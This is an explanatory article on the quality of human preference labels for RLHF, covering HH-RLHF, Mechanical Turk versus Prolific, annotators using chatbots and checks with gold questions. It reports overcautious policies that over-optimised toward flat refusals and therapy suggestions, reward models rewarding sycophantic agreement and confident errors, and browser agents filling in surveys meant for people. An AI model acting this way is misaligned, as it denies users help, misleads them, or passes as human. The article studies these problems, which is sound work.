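This inference rests on small differences, and with 320 comparisons, each rate has a margin of error of about five points. The reward model had also trained on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before it trained on any annotator's labels, and that earlier training may explain some of its agreement with researchers.

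### Dead links and confident mistakes

The reward model trained on the annotators' labels did learn much of what Anthropic wanted. It chose the better answer 86% of the time on a set of comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. People averaged 75% on the same test.

In three of the comparisons, however, the reward model was confidently wrong, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. The worst case was a question about how US presidential elections work. The better answer apologised for not knowing and suggested a Google search. The worse one claimed to have looked this up on a government website, then said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading answer themselves but had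 trained the reward model only on answers written by models, so the unfamiliar text may partly explain the error.

The annotators had a similar weakness. They often preferred answers with broken web links, which Bai and colleagues call one of the simplest possible lies to expose. OpenAI had not mentioned copying in its 2019 instructions, but Anthropic warned annotators in its detailed instructions that the assistant often made up websites and that they should view any link "with great suspicion". Checking a link takes time, and someone paid by the task earns nothing extra for it. Selecting people for their writing would not have solved this, because a person can hold a lively, varied conversation without checking links.

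Anthropic published the data as HH-RLHF, and other researchers have since looked for such preferences in it. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that annotators were 14 percentage points less likely to choose an answer if it expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, with length held constant. The two answers differed on this feature in 23% of pairs. The measure does not separate evasion from honest doubt, and some of the penalty was surely deserved, since evasive answers are often useless.

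*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked at individual words in human preference data and found that people penalised hedges but did not reward emphatic expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in rejected answers. Training on such labels can encourage an assistant to drop its caveats.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in five reward models from other developers, including some of the best available. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer had a hedge.

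Annotators might also have rewarded agreement with their own views, since they were acting as the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons using 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer annotators preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6%. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

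Much of this preference for agreement may be harmless, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that the preferred answer in HH-RLHF was more validating than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%. The gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Among voters on the public website Chatbot Arena, the gap for such invalid claims was 23.4 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference depends partly on who is asked and what they are asked to judge, though the two datasets also differ in their conversations and models.

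These studies all examine labels or reward models, but for harmful requests Bai and colleagues could also trace a problem in the labels through to the policy. Red-teamers always picked the more harmful answer, so after the first turn the data rarely showed what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request would look like, and a flat refusal was enough to earn a high score. Early policies over-optimised for this and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, until Anthropic trained on a larger share of ordinary requests. The problem came from the question annotators were asked, so a different selection test would probably not have helped. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the public dataset, also found that training on it could make models exaggeratedly cautious, and that how cautious they became varied with the demographic group mentioned. *Elephant in the Room* (2024)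 later removed empty, repetitive, toxic and vague comparisons from the data.

### Weekly retraining with a changing workforce

For about five weeks near the end of the project, Anthropic retrained its models roughly every week. Annotators talked to the latest policy and compared its answers. The researchers then added the new labels to the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy. They expected comparisons of better answers to help the reward model make finer distinctions. Annotators clearly preferred the resulting policies.

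These policies also had more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained two policies with identical settings on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the start of the project, and the other used equal parts from the start, an intermediate stage and the weekly retraining. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy.

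The experiment rules out the amount of data and the settings as explanations, but not changes in the annotators. Bai and colleagues warn that the pool of annotators was not fixed and that its quality probably improved. Partway through, they also sent the select group advice on more advanced ways to test the model. During the weekly retraining, Upwork annotators could rewrite an answer instead of only choosing one, although this affected less than 10% of the new data. The second policy could therefore have been better because of better answers to compare, better annotators or both. Having one group of annotators label comparisons from all three stages would have separated these explanations.

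The reward model's accuracy does not show whether the annotators improved. Its final version predicted 74% of annotators' choices in the earliest data, 70% in the intermediate data and 67% in the latest. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of choosing between two good answers, and that difficulty could easily have hidden an improvement in the annotators.

The same pool of annotators also judged the finished models. About 57% of the time, they preferred the assistant's answers to those of professional writers whom Anthropic had hired separately on Upwork. The researchers advise caution about this result, partly because many of the writers' questions were easy. In one example, about the origin of the word "gaol", the assistant made small mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book. An annotator who misses such errors when labelling training data will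 probably miss them again when judging the finished model.

Judgements from the same pool of annotators can still reveal some over-optimisation. As training went on, annotators' preference for the newer policies grew less than the reward model had predicted, partly because their real conversations differed from the training prompts. Developers need a test that does not rely on annotators to detect mistakes that annotators share. Bai and colleagues used TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Their larger models scored better on it after RLHF, which they attribute to telling annotators that "lying isn't helpful". These models were trained only on data collected before the weekly retraining, so the result does not show whether retraining made the assistant more truthful or only more appealing to its annotators.

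## Mechanical Turk and Prolific compared, and the closure of Mechanical Turk in 2026

Anthropic's researchers found it easier to get good conversations on Upwork than on Mechanical Turk, but they also paid people differently on the two platforms. Comparisons of Mechanical Turk with Prolific, the research panel that checks identity documents, come closer to isolating the platform's effect, because several teams gave the same task to people on both. Prolific participants mostly did better than ordinary Mechanical Turk workers and about as well as carefully chosen ones. Most of these teams studied only labels or survey answers. One trained small models on its labels, and none trained a chatbot.

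### The same fairness questions on both platforms

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) asked annotators about fairness in content moderation, using pairs of online comments that differed only in the group they mentioned. In one pair, one comment asked what town someone lived in and how many Muslims lived there, and the other asked the same about Lutherans. Annotators could answer that deleting only one comment would be unfair, that deleting the first or the second would be easier to justify, or that deleting either one alone would be fine. They then guessed how the average American would answer.

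Annotators compared two texts and picked an answer from a fixed list, as they do in preference labeling. But they were judging whether the texts deserved the same treatment, a moral question without an agreed answer. In Coyne's terms, their answers were evidence about what people believe.

The researchers recruited 500 people in the US from each platform, and each person judged 20 pairs. The 1,500 pairs were the ones in an earlier dataset on which annotators had disagreed most. Choosing these pairs made differences between groups easier to detect, but it also means the results overstate how much people disagree about ordinary moderation.

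Collecting usable answers was much harder on Mechanical Turk. The researchers admitted only workers with at least 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 95%, but could use just 140 of the first 500 submissions. Many of the others seemed to come from bots or from people who made no effort. The researchers identified these submissions partly by asking every worker to explain one answer in writing.

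They then made new workers answer two multiple-choice questions correctly before starting. The share of usable submissions rose from 28% to 65%, but far fewer people took part. The first 500 submissions had arrived in four hours, while the next 203 took about three weeks. Usable submissions therefore fell from about 35 an hour to about six a day. The researchers dropped the test to save time, and both quality and speed returned to roughly their earlier levels.

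On Prolific they asked for 1,000 completed tasks and a 97% approval rate, because only about 300 people there had completed 5,000. They describe Prolific's data as better but give no comparable acceptance figure.

The published dataset therefore compares only people whose work passed the researchers' checks. A developer who took the first 500 Mechanical Turk submissions without checking them would have gotten mostly unusable labels.

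### How much the difference in people matters

The two groups differed in several ways, even after the checks:

| Share of annotators | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 16.2% | 24.8% |
| Independent | 31.2% | 21.4% |
| Democrat | 52.6% | 53.8% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 54.6% | 66.6% |
| LGBTQ+ | 20.6% | 14.8% |
| White | 71.4% | 76.2% |
| Aged 38 or over | 55.2% | 55.0% |

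Prolific's sample was less conservative, less educated and more sexually diverse than Mechanical Turk's. Some of these traits were associated with different answers. Lerner and colleagues grouped the answers into "unfair", meaning that both comments should get the same treatment, and "not unfair". The odds of answering "not unfair" were 0.79 times as high for annotators whose education ended with high school as for graduates, 0.81 times as high for independents as for Democrats, and 0.85 times as high for people aged 38 or over as for younger people. (The paper's text reverses the age difference, but its regression results show this direction.) Gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity had no clear effect on annotators' own opinions, though race and LGBTQ+ identity did affect their guesses about the average American.

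Lerner and colleagues do not report whether the platform itself affected the answers, but their odds allow a rough estimate of the effect of demographic differences. Multiplying each trait's effect by the gap between the two samples puts the Prolific group's expected odds of answering "not unfair" about 6% lower. About 44% of answers on Mechanical Turk were "not unfair", so the expected share on Prolific is about 42.5%. This 1.5-percentage-point gap is an average over 1,500 pairs and could be much larger for comments about a particular group, but it suggests that the demographic differences between these platforms are too small to change most labels.

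The estimate does not account for other differences between the platforms. A Mechanical Turk worker and a Prolific worker of the same age, education and politics might still answer differently, perhaps because one takes the work more seriously. Adding the platform to the regression would have tested this. Lerner and colleagues instead merged the two samples because they judged their demographics and levels of disagreement to be very similar, although their appendix describes the two populations as "quite different" in age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity.

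Similar levels of disagreement are also a weak reason to merge samples. The researchers measured disagreement on each pair as one minus the sum of the squared shares of each answer. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other answer "unfair", both groups score 0.48, even though their majorities gave opposite answers.

Annotators can give identical answers for different reasons. About 8.5% of annotators wanted equal treatment for every pair, and many of them explained that they opposed moderation altogether. Their labels look the same as those of someone who considered each pair and decided it deserved equal treatment.

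### Classifiers trained on different groups' labels

Lerner and colleagues next tested whether differences between annotators carried over to models trained on their labels. They used classifiers based on BERT, a small language model, to predict whether an annotator would answer "unfair". Such a classifier has a similar role to a reward model.

The new pairs were so contentious that classifiers trained on them alone barely beat chance. The researchers therefore added labels from the earlier dataset, but most of those recorded only guesses about the average American. Each classifier therefore learned what a group thought other Americans believed, which may differ from what the group's members believed themselves.

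The researchers trained separate classifiers on labels from men and women, White and non-White people, younger and older people, and supporters of different political parties. They repeated the training with 20 random splits of the data and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each of the two labels, so random guessing scores 50%.

Classifiers did not generally score best on the group whose labels they were trained on. Those trained on labels from people under 38 scored 60.5% on that group and 62.9% on older people. Those trained on older people's labels scored 55.0% on the younger group and 59.1% on the older one. Younger people's labels were better training data for predicting both groups. Independents were the easiest political group to predict, whichever party's supporters had supplied the training labels.

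Classifiers trained on labels from annotators of different genders, races and age groups differed significantly in accuracy on a shared test set. Lerner and colleagues conclude that annotators' traits affect the models, though not in a way that is easy to interpret. The differences could also reflect the amount of training data, since two thirds of the annotators were White and the classifiers trained on their labels had more of it. Another possible cause is that some groups disagreed among themselves more than others. A difference in accuracy also does not show that two classifiers favour different moderation decisions.

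The results suggest even less about the choice between Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The platforms differed in education and LGBTQ+ identity, but the earlier dataset recorded neither, so the researchers could not train classifiers on labels from those groups. The two samples divided in almost the same proportions at age 38. They differed in politics, but the paper reports no significant difference between classifiers trained on labels from different parties' supporters.

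The paper also tests a remedy for an unbalanced sample. The researchers combined the groups' classifiers by vote, so that each group counted equally however many labels it had supplied. The vote was significantly more accurate than a single classifier trained on everyone's labels for nine of 24 combinations of annotators' gender, race, age and politics, and never significantly less accurate. Part of the gain may come from combining several models, which often improves accuracy. A comparison with a vote among several classifiers each trained on everyone's labels would have shown how much the equal weighting added.

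Lerner and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that a model trained to satisfy such a classifier would adopt its preferences. They did not train such a model, so their evidence covers only the classifier, which is equivalent to a reward model.

### Vetted and unvetted workers

In other comparisons, vetting made a bigger difference than the platform. Łajewska and Balog (2023), in *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search*, asked people to highlight the parts of a passage that answered a question. They hired five people per passage from Prolific, five ordinary Mechanical Turk workers, and five with Amazon's "Masters" qualification. They rejected poor work before comparing the groups:

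| Annotators | Work accepted | Agreement | Similarity to experts | Cost per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, Masters | 90% | 0.18 | 0.54 | $0.38 |
| Prolific | 79% | 0.14 | 0.50 | $0.51 |
| Mechanical Turk, ordinary | 50% | 0.02 | 0.36 | $0.36 |

Agreement here is the amount of text that all five people highlighted divided by the amount that at least one of them highlighted, so one careless person can bring it close to zero. The experts, three trained PhD students, reached only 0.25. Similarity to experts measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the highlighting overlaps with the students'.

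Masters and ordinary Mechanical Turk workers differed by 0.18 in their similarity to the experts, while Masters and Prolific participants differed by only 0.04. The order of the top two could easily change with another task, since this test covered 22 questions on two topics. The larger gap between Masters and ordinary workers is stronger evidence of a real difference, and it suggests that the Masters qualification, which workers earned by satisfying earlier customers, was somewhat informative about accuracy on this task.

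For their full dataset, Łajewska and Balog stopped relying on the Masters label. They offered a qualification test to all Mechanical Turk workers, and 20 people completed it. They kept the best 15, gave them feedback after each day's batch and discussed difficult cases with them on Slack. On the questions from the first test, agreement among three of these workers per passage was 0.38, compared with 0.25 among the three experts.

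But their similarity to the experts was 0.54, the same as for the Masters who had received no coaching. The researchers interpret the two figures together as a sign of high-quality data. The figures could also mean that selection and discussion made the workers more consistent with one another without bringing them closer to the experts. The experts themselves often disagreed, so a worker who chose differently from them was not necessarily wrong.

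Naderi and Cutler (2025) run tests at Microsoft in which people compare a processed video with the original. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, they vetted people because some workers outside the US reach US-only tasks through a remote desktop, which lets them control a computer in another country. The connection compresses the video again, so these workers judge different pictures from the ones the researchers sent.

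Over six months, Naderi and Cutler detected at least one remote-desktop connection from 68% of 1,834 Mechanical Turk workers who were supposedly in the US, compared with 3% of 3,180 Prolific participants. Some Mechanical Turk workers also passed gold questions without judging the videos, apparently by comparing file sizes. When Naderi and Cutler retested 26 people with suspicious records, 15 answered correctly until the researchers made the worse video the larger file.

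They then ran the same quality test five times on each platform, with a new group each time. They invited only workers they had already vetted on Mechanical Turk, and people with at least 500 submissions and a 98% approval rate on Prolific. Average scores for each type and level of distortion had a correlation of 0.99 between runs on each platform and 0.96 between the two platforms.

The one difference that remained after vetting was that Prolific participants gave significantly lower scores to videos with frozen frames. Naderi and Cutler do not establish the cause. Some remote-desktop users may have gone undetected on Mechanical Turk, and such users had failed to notice severe freezes in an earlier test. Repeating the test on one platform would not have revealed the difference, because each platform reproduced its own scores well.

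*Online panels in social science research* (2019) also found a large effect of screening among survey participants. On Mechanical Turk, 90% of participants who had passed a screening test went on to pass all four attention checks, which are questions that catch people who are not reading. On Prime Panels, another source of participants, 78% of those who had passed the screening passed all four, compared with 45% of those who had failed it. This 33-point gap was larger than the 12-point gap between screened participants on the two platforms, which favoured Mechanical Turk.

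Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers*, argue from such evidence that researchers should not blame the platform, since researchers have effective and well-documented ways to secure good data. They were responding to a report that only 14 of 529 Mechanical Turk participants in one study were "human beings", which many readers took as a verdict on the whole marketplace.

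Vetting can close most of the gap, but the platform determines how much vetting is necessary and how many people remain afterwards. In Naderi and Cutler's repeated tests, an average run had 21 participants on Mechanical Turk and 157 on Prolific. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) found that each participant whose answers were good enough to use cost researchers $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $1.90 on Prolific.

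Some attention checks also become less useful as participants get used to them. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025) found that Mechanical Turk participants did reasonably well on common attention checks, but most failed an infrequency test, which uses statements that almost nobody could truthfully agree with. Prolific participants were consistently the most attentive. Relying on the common checks alone would have understated the difference between the two groups.

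The broadest comparison, *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, covers 13,053 people. According to a published summary, Prolific ranked in the top group for attention, effort and honesty, and open Mechanical Turk in the bottom group. Putting two attention checks near the start of the survey improved the answers without making the samples less representative. But people in samples with demographic quotas, which resembled the US population more closely, often answered less carefully. A developer who wants to know what the public thinks may therefore have to accept more careless labels or spend more on removing them.

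### Annotators who use chatbots

A high approval rate does not guarantee that participants write their own answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. Everyone was in the US and had an approval rate above 98%. The survey page recorded keystrokes, copying, pasting and switches to other browser tabs.

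Xu and Malkin flagged a participant as a likely chatbot user for any of four reasons:

- The person copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere.
- The person pasted text at least once for every question that needed a written answer.
- The pasted text contained words from a chatbot's interface, such as "Ask ChatGPT".
- The person admitted to using AI.

These rules flagged four people on Prolific, or 8%, and 41 on Mechanical Turk, or 83.7%. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 19% for Prolific and about 71% to 92% for Mechanical Turk.

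Those margins assume that every participant was a separate person. On Mechanical Turk, 20 of the 49 participants (40.8%) shared closely related internet addresses with others, which may mean that some were working together or that one person held several accounts. No Prolific participants shared such addresses. If all 20 were among those flagged, excluding them would leave 29 people, of whom 21 (72%) would still be flagged.

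The bigger uncertainty is whether the rules identify chatbot users correctly. Xu and Malkin devised them after inspecting the same responses, and had no independent record of who had used a chatbot. The rules would wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in a separate document and pastes them in, and would miss someone who retypes a chatbot's answer. Admissions are also hard to interpret, because a person clicking at random may "admit" to using AI, but admissions added only two people to the Mechanical Turk total. Even a correct flag does not show whether someone had a chatbot invent an opinion or tidy their grammar.

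Chatbot use on Mechanical Turk was already common two years earlier. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers used language models for a text summarisation task. Their study and Xu and Malkin's used different tasks and detection methods, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure how fast the practice grew.

Disabling copying and pasting did not restore good answers on Mechanical Turk. When Xu and Malkin tried it with another 51 workers, 29.4% gave useless replies, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation. Another 13.7% sent no keystroke data, which suggests that they had tampered with the survey page. On Prolific, the researchers asked 50 new participants to promise not to use AI, and the rules flagged none of them. With so few people, the fall from four flagged participants to none could be due to chance.

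### From survey answers to preference labels

These figures come from written answers, where a chatbot saves a lot of typing. A preference label is usually a click, so there is no typing to save. But most of the effort in labelling goes into reading the two answers, and an annotator could avoid that by asking a chatbot which is better. Rules based on pasted text would miss this, because the annotator would not need to paste anything back.

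Xu and Malkin's multiple-choice questions provide some evidence about answers that only require a click. Only 67.4% of flagged participants correctly answered a question about a paragraph they had just read, compared with 90.9% of the others. All the chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. Flagged participants' opinions also differed from the others' on six of nine questions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms. But 41 of the 46 people flagged in the main conditions were on Mechanical Turk, so these differences may partly reflect the platform.

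Careless clicking and chatbot use would affect a reward model differently. If someone clicks without reading and the order of the answers is random, the errors are mostly random, and more labels can compensate for them. If many annotators consult the same chatbot, their labels share its mistakes and biases.

Shared answers would also make the labels look better. If each annotator is right 75.5% of the time and makes independent mistakes, two annotators agree on 63% of comparisons. If eight in ten instead copy one chatbot that is also right 75.5% of the time, agreement rises to about 87% because most pairs of annotators are repeating the same chatbot, but the labels are no more accurate. A developer who selected annotators for agreement would tend to keep the chatbot users and drop the people who read the responses themselves.

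The evidence applies more directly to the text that annotators write for RLHF. They often write prompts, as they did for Anthropic in 2022, or example answers for a model to imitate. If they get this text from a chatbot, the developer pays for human writing but trains on another model's output. Anthropic's workers finished before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the later figures for Mechanical Turk do not apply to them.

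Detection is likely to get harder as participants start to use browser agents, AI systems that operate web pages themselves. Xu and Malkin tried three of them on the drone survey in February 2026. Gemini's agent refused every time. When simply told to fill in the survey, Perplexity's agent completed it in all ten attempts and Claude's in five. Claude's agent refused whenever the survey asked for answers from real people. When it did take part, its typing produced no paste events, so it would have escaped all three rules that depend on pasted text. It nearly always disclosed that it was an AI when the survey asked, but an agent instructed to lie might not.

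### Amazon closes Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Mechanical Turk on 30 July 2026, according to a notice on the site, and closed it permanently on 30 September. Amazon gave its only public reason in a homepage banner: "Following an assessment, we've made the decision to close AWS Mechanical Turk". The Next Web points out that Amazon did not say what it had assessed. Chatbot use may have made the marketplace less valuable, but Amazon has not cited this as a reason.

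Other factors had also weakened the marketplace. Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser with the advocacy group Turkopticon, told CNBC that it had declined for years as Amazon did less to improve it and competitors appeared. Many workers had already moved to those competitors.

The closure also affects developers who never used Mechanical Turk directly. Customers of two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, could send labelling or review work to Mechanical Turk workers. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) state that this option ended on the same day.

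Mechanical Turk was a full-time job for some workers. Krystal Kauffman began working there in 2015, after an illness meant that she had to earn a living from home. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), she describes typically underpaid tasks, from surveys to content moderation and AI training, and rejects the idea that workers simply chose to accept low pay. The studies of bots and shared addresses describe only part of the workforce, which also included workers like Kauffman and the Masters who outperformed Prolific participants in Łajewska and Balog's test.

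Researchers can no longer repeat the comparisons on Mechanical Turk, or collect new data there as Anthropic did in 2022. Datasets built with Mechanical Turk workers, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, remain in use, so those workers' judgements can still influence new models.

### Where labelling work goes now

The Next Web reports that the market for labelled data has grown, and that companies including Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people to train models. The newer companies sell access to people they have chosen, often for their professional knowledge, instead of running an open marketplace.

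This change addresses some of the problems on Mechanical Turk. A vendor that interviews people, checks their backgrounds and monitors their computers, as Mercor did with the writer Katya, should find it easier to exclude bots and duplicate accounts. Monitoring software could also record whether an annotator consults a chatbot. But none of the studies that compared Mechanical Turk with Prolific included a managed vendor, so they do not show that vendors supply better preference labels. In 2019, annotators whom Scale AI managed for OpenAI rewarded copied summaries, and better identity checks would not have prevented this.

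Buying finished labels can also hide problems that researchers noticed on Mechanical Turk by collecting the data themselves. Lerner and colleagues read their first submissions and found that 72% were unusable. Xu and Malkin could count pasted answers and related addresses because they ran the survey page. A developer who receives only a file of preference labels would need the vendor's rejection rates and activity records to make the same checks.

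Prolific's advantage may not last. The low rates of remote-desktop and chatbot use on Prolific were measured before Mechanical Turk closed, and people who relied on Mechanical Turk now have a stronger reason to join other platforms. Prolific's identity checks and waiting list should keep out many duplicate accounts, but they cannot stop a real person from asking a chatbot for an answer. Naderi and Cutler recommend continuing to test for remote desktops on every platform, because a platform's users can change.

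## Gold questions and repeated items: two 2025 methods for checking annotators

Identity checks do not show whether an annotator read both answers before choosing one, so a developer has to check the labels. Two papers with four authors in common compare ways of doing this and examine how to pay annotators for the quality of their work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving annotators some pairs of answers twice. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes mixing in gold questions, which have a trusted answer. Neither paper trains a reward model or a policy on the labels of annotators who pass, so their evidence covers only the link between annotators and labels.

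### Why preference labels are hard to check

Two careful annotators can disagree about a preference label without either being wrong, whereas anyone can see the mistake when an annotator labels a photo of a cat as a dog. Liu, Wang and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer, a public dataset, in which the prompt asks for the history of the bed. Both answers go from simple ancient platforms to medieval canopies to modern adjustable beds, but one mentions water beds and the other mentions futons. A developer who sees which answer an annotator chose learns almost nothing about how carefully they chose it.

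Testing the finished model does not help much either. Developers pool labels from many annotators, often with labels from AI models, and then score the trained model on dozens of measures, so they cannot tell from a poor score which annotator caused it.

### Labelling the same pair twice

The usual check is to have an expert relabel some of an annotator's work. To analyse it, Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that an annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. On the pairs they judge carefully, they choose answer A with probability p, the share of the whole population that would prefer it. The employer cannot observe η. It sees only whether the annotator and the expert agree, which happens with probability

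(1 + c̄η) / 2

where c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½) over all pairs, and q is the probability that the expert picks A.

If p and q are both 60%, a perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time, while someone tossing a coin agrees 50% of the time. If both are 95%, the careful annotator agrees 90.5% of the time. Expert checks therefore work well on clear pairs but badly on close ones.

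The researchers also calculated that, for any such check, the chance of passing a careless annotator plus the chance of failing a careful one is at least ½e^(−nD). Here n is the number of labels checked, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the labels the two annotators would produce. On three of four public datasets, even an ideal checker who knew every p would need between 100 and 500 labels to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. On the fourth, from the AI developer Skywork, far fewer labels would be enough because most pairs were clear.

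For an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, that could mean rechecking several hundred of them. An employer that can afford so many expert labels could train the model on them instead, and it would still have to check the expert's work.

Under the alternative, the annotator labels n randomly chosen pairs a second time. The two labels match with probability

(1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

where δ/2 is the chance that a careful person changes their mind. The researchers mostly set δ at 0.02. An annotator who is always careful then matches their earlier label on 99% of repeated pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time matches on 89%. Since p does not appear in the formula, two people with opposite tastes can both score well.

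Which method is better depends on whether careful annotators agree more often with themselves or with the expert. In the simulations, repeated items had the biggest advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset with the most evenly balanced pairs. The researchers simulated the repeated labels instead of collecting them, using values of δ they chose and the datasets' estimates of p, which came from reward models, people's ratings or GPT-4's scores.

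### How often people change their minds

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people from Prolific compared replies to their own ChatGPT queries, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

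If these people were careful both times, the 68.0% match rate implies a δ of 0.64. An employer that assumed a δ of 0.02 would conclude that they had been careful on only 37% of pairs. The sample is small, so the margin of error is about 11 points. Participants could also answer "about the same", which the formula does not allow for and which probably lowered the match rate. Still, the gap between the two values of δ is large enough to cast doubt on the assumption that careful people rarely change their minds.

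A rough comparison suggests that neither method is always better. At a match rate of 68%, repeated items would reveal more than expert checks for conversations like Anthropic's in 2022, where annotators and researchers agreed 63% of the time, but less for OpenAI's 2020 summaries, where they agreed 77% of the time. The tasks are too different for a more exact comparison.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found extreme reversals in PRISM, where annotators also scored individual answers. One person scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and 54. Another scored a reply that merely repeated the prompt at 47 and 1. These are individual examples, and most popular RLHF datasets lack the repeated items needed to measure how common such reversals are.

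Inconsistent annotators can be given less weight instead of being excluded. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of how robots should behave around people, had all participants annotate the same 20 scenarios again and gave more weight to those whose answers were more stable. This was meant to reduce noise without removing real differences in preference.

A more serious weakness is that the model assumes every careless annotator chooses at random. Repeated items can detect random error, but they miss most systematic error. Someone who always picks the longer answer will match their earlier label every time, and so will someone who asks a chatbot that always gives the same verdict. OpenAI's 2019 annotators could have passed by choosing the copied summary twice. Reversing the order of the answers would catch someone who always clicks on the left, but it wouldn't catch any of these annotators.

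### Choosing gold questions

Gold questions can catch a mistake that an annotator makes consistently, unless the answer key contains the same mistake. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that a good gold question has a clear answer and looks like the annotator's other items.

A gold question needs a clear answer because an annotator who gets a close call "wrong" may have thought about it carefully. To find clear pairs, the researchers use a reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer the first answer in each pair, then select the pairs with estimates furthest from 50%. For the 10% of pairs with the most extreme estimates, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time in most of the six preference datasets they tested.

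They suggest that human experts could then check the selected pairs. This check seems important, because a test built only from a reward model's confident choices would favour annotators whose judgments match the model's. Fein and colleagues found that five reward models penalised hedged answers, so an annotator who rewards honest doubt could fail a test based on such a model. An answer key also makes little sense for annotators who, in Coyne's terms, have the authority to speak for the public.

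Gold questions must look ordinary because annotators who recognise them can answer them carefully and guess the rest. These annotators would score very well, but most of their labels would be useless. Some Mechanical Turk workers in Naderi and Cutler's video tests passed gold questions by comparing file sizes. Annotators can also work together to identify the gold questions, which is easier when there are only a few. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred.

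These two requirements can conflict. If most pairs in a dataset are close, a pair with an obvious answer stands out.

The researchers tested the value of disguising gold questions on 90 people from Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF and chose the safer response in each. Two of the pairs were gold questions. For half the participants, these looked like the other pairs. For the other half, they included an instruction to select a particular response, as attention checks in surveys often do. Anyone who got both gold questions right earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

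| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both gold questions right | Accuracy, at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated accurate from inaccurate annotators better, but the evidence is weak. With 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, the 4.1-point difference between the gaps has a margin of error of roughly ten points.

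The comparison also had a flaw. In the published version of the task, one instruction was to select a reply explaining how to hurt an ex-partner on social media, although the task was to choose the safer reply. Someone who judged the replies carefully but missed that instruction would have failed.

The other seven pairs also had clear answers, so the experiment does not show whether people who pass gold questions do better when the answer is less clear. It also cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it.

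Gold questions are hard to set for anonymous users of a product. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and using their choices as evidence of their reliability.

### How long should the test be?

A developer can use gold questions as a qualification test, as AlpacaFarm did in 2023, or hide them in paid work. In both cases, a short test leaves a lot to luck. Take a test of 25 questions with a pass mark of 18. An annotator who is right 60% of the time passes with probability

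Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25 − k), summed from k = 18 to 25

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k questions right. This comes to about 15%. For an annotator who is right 80% of the time, the same calculation gives about 89%. The test therefore admits about one in seven of the weaker annotators and rejects one in nine of the stronger ones.

Raising the pass mark to 20 would admit only 3% of the weaker annotators but reject 38% of the stronger ones. A longer test with the same percentage pass mark reduces both errors. The costs below assume two minutes per question and pay of $12 an hour:

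| Questions | Pass mark | Weaker annotators who pass | Stronger annotators who fail | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 15% | 11% | $10 |
| 50 | 36 | 5% | 6% | $20 |
| 100 | 72 | 0.8% | 2% | $40 |

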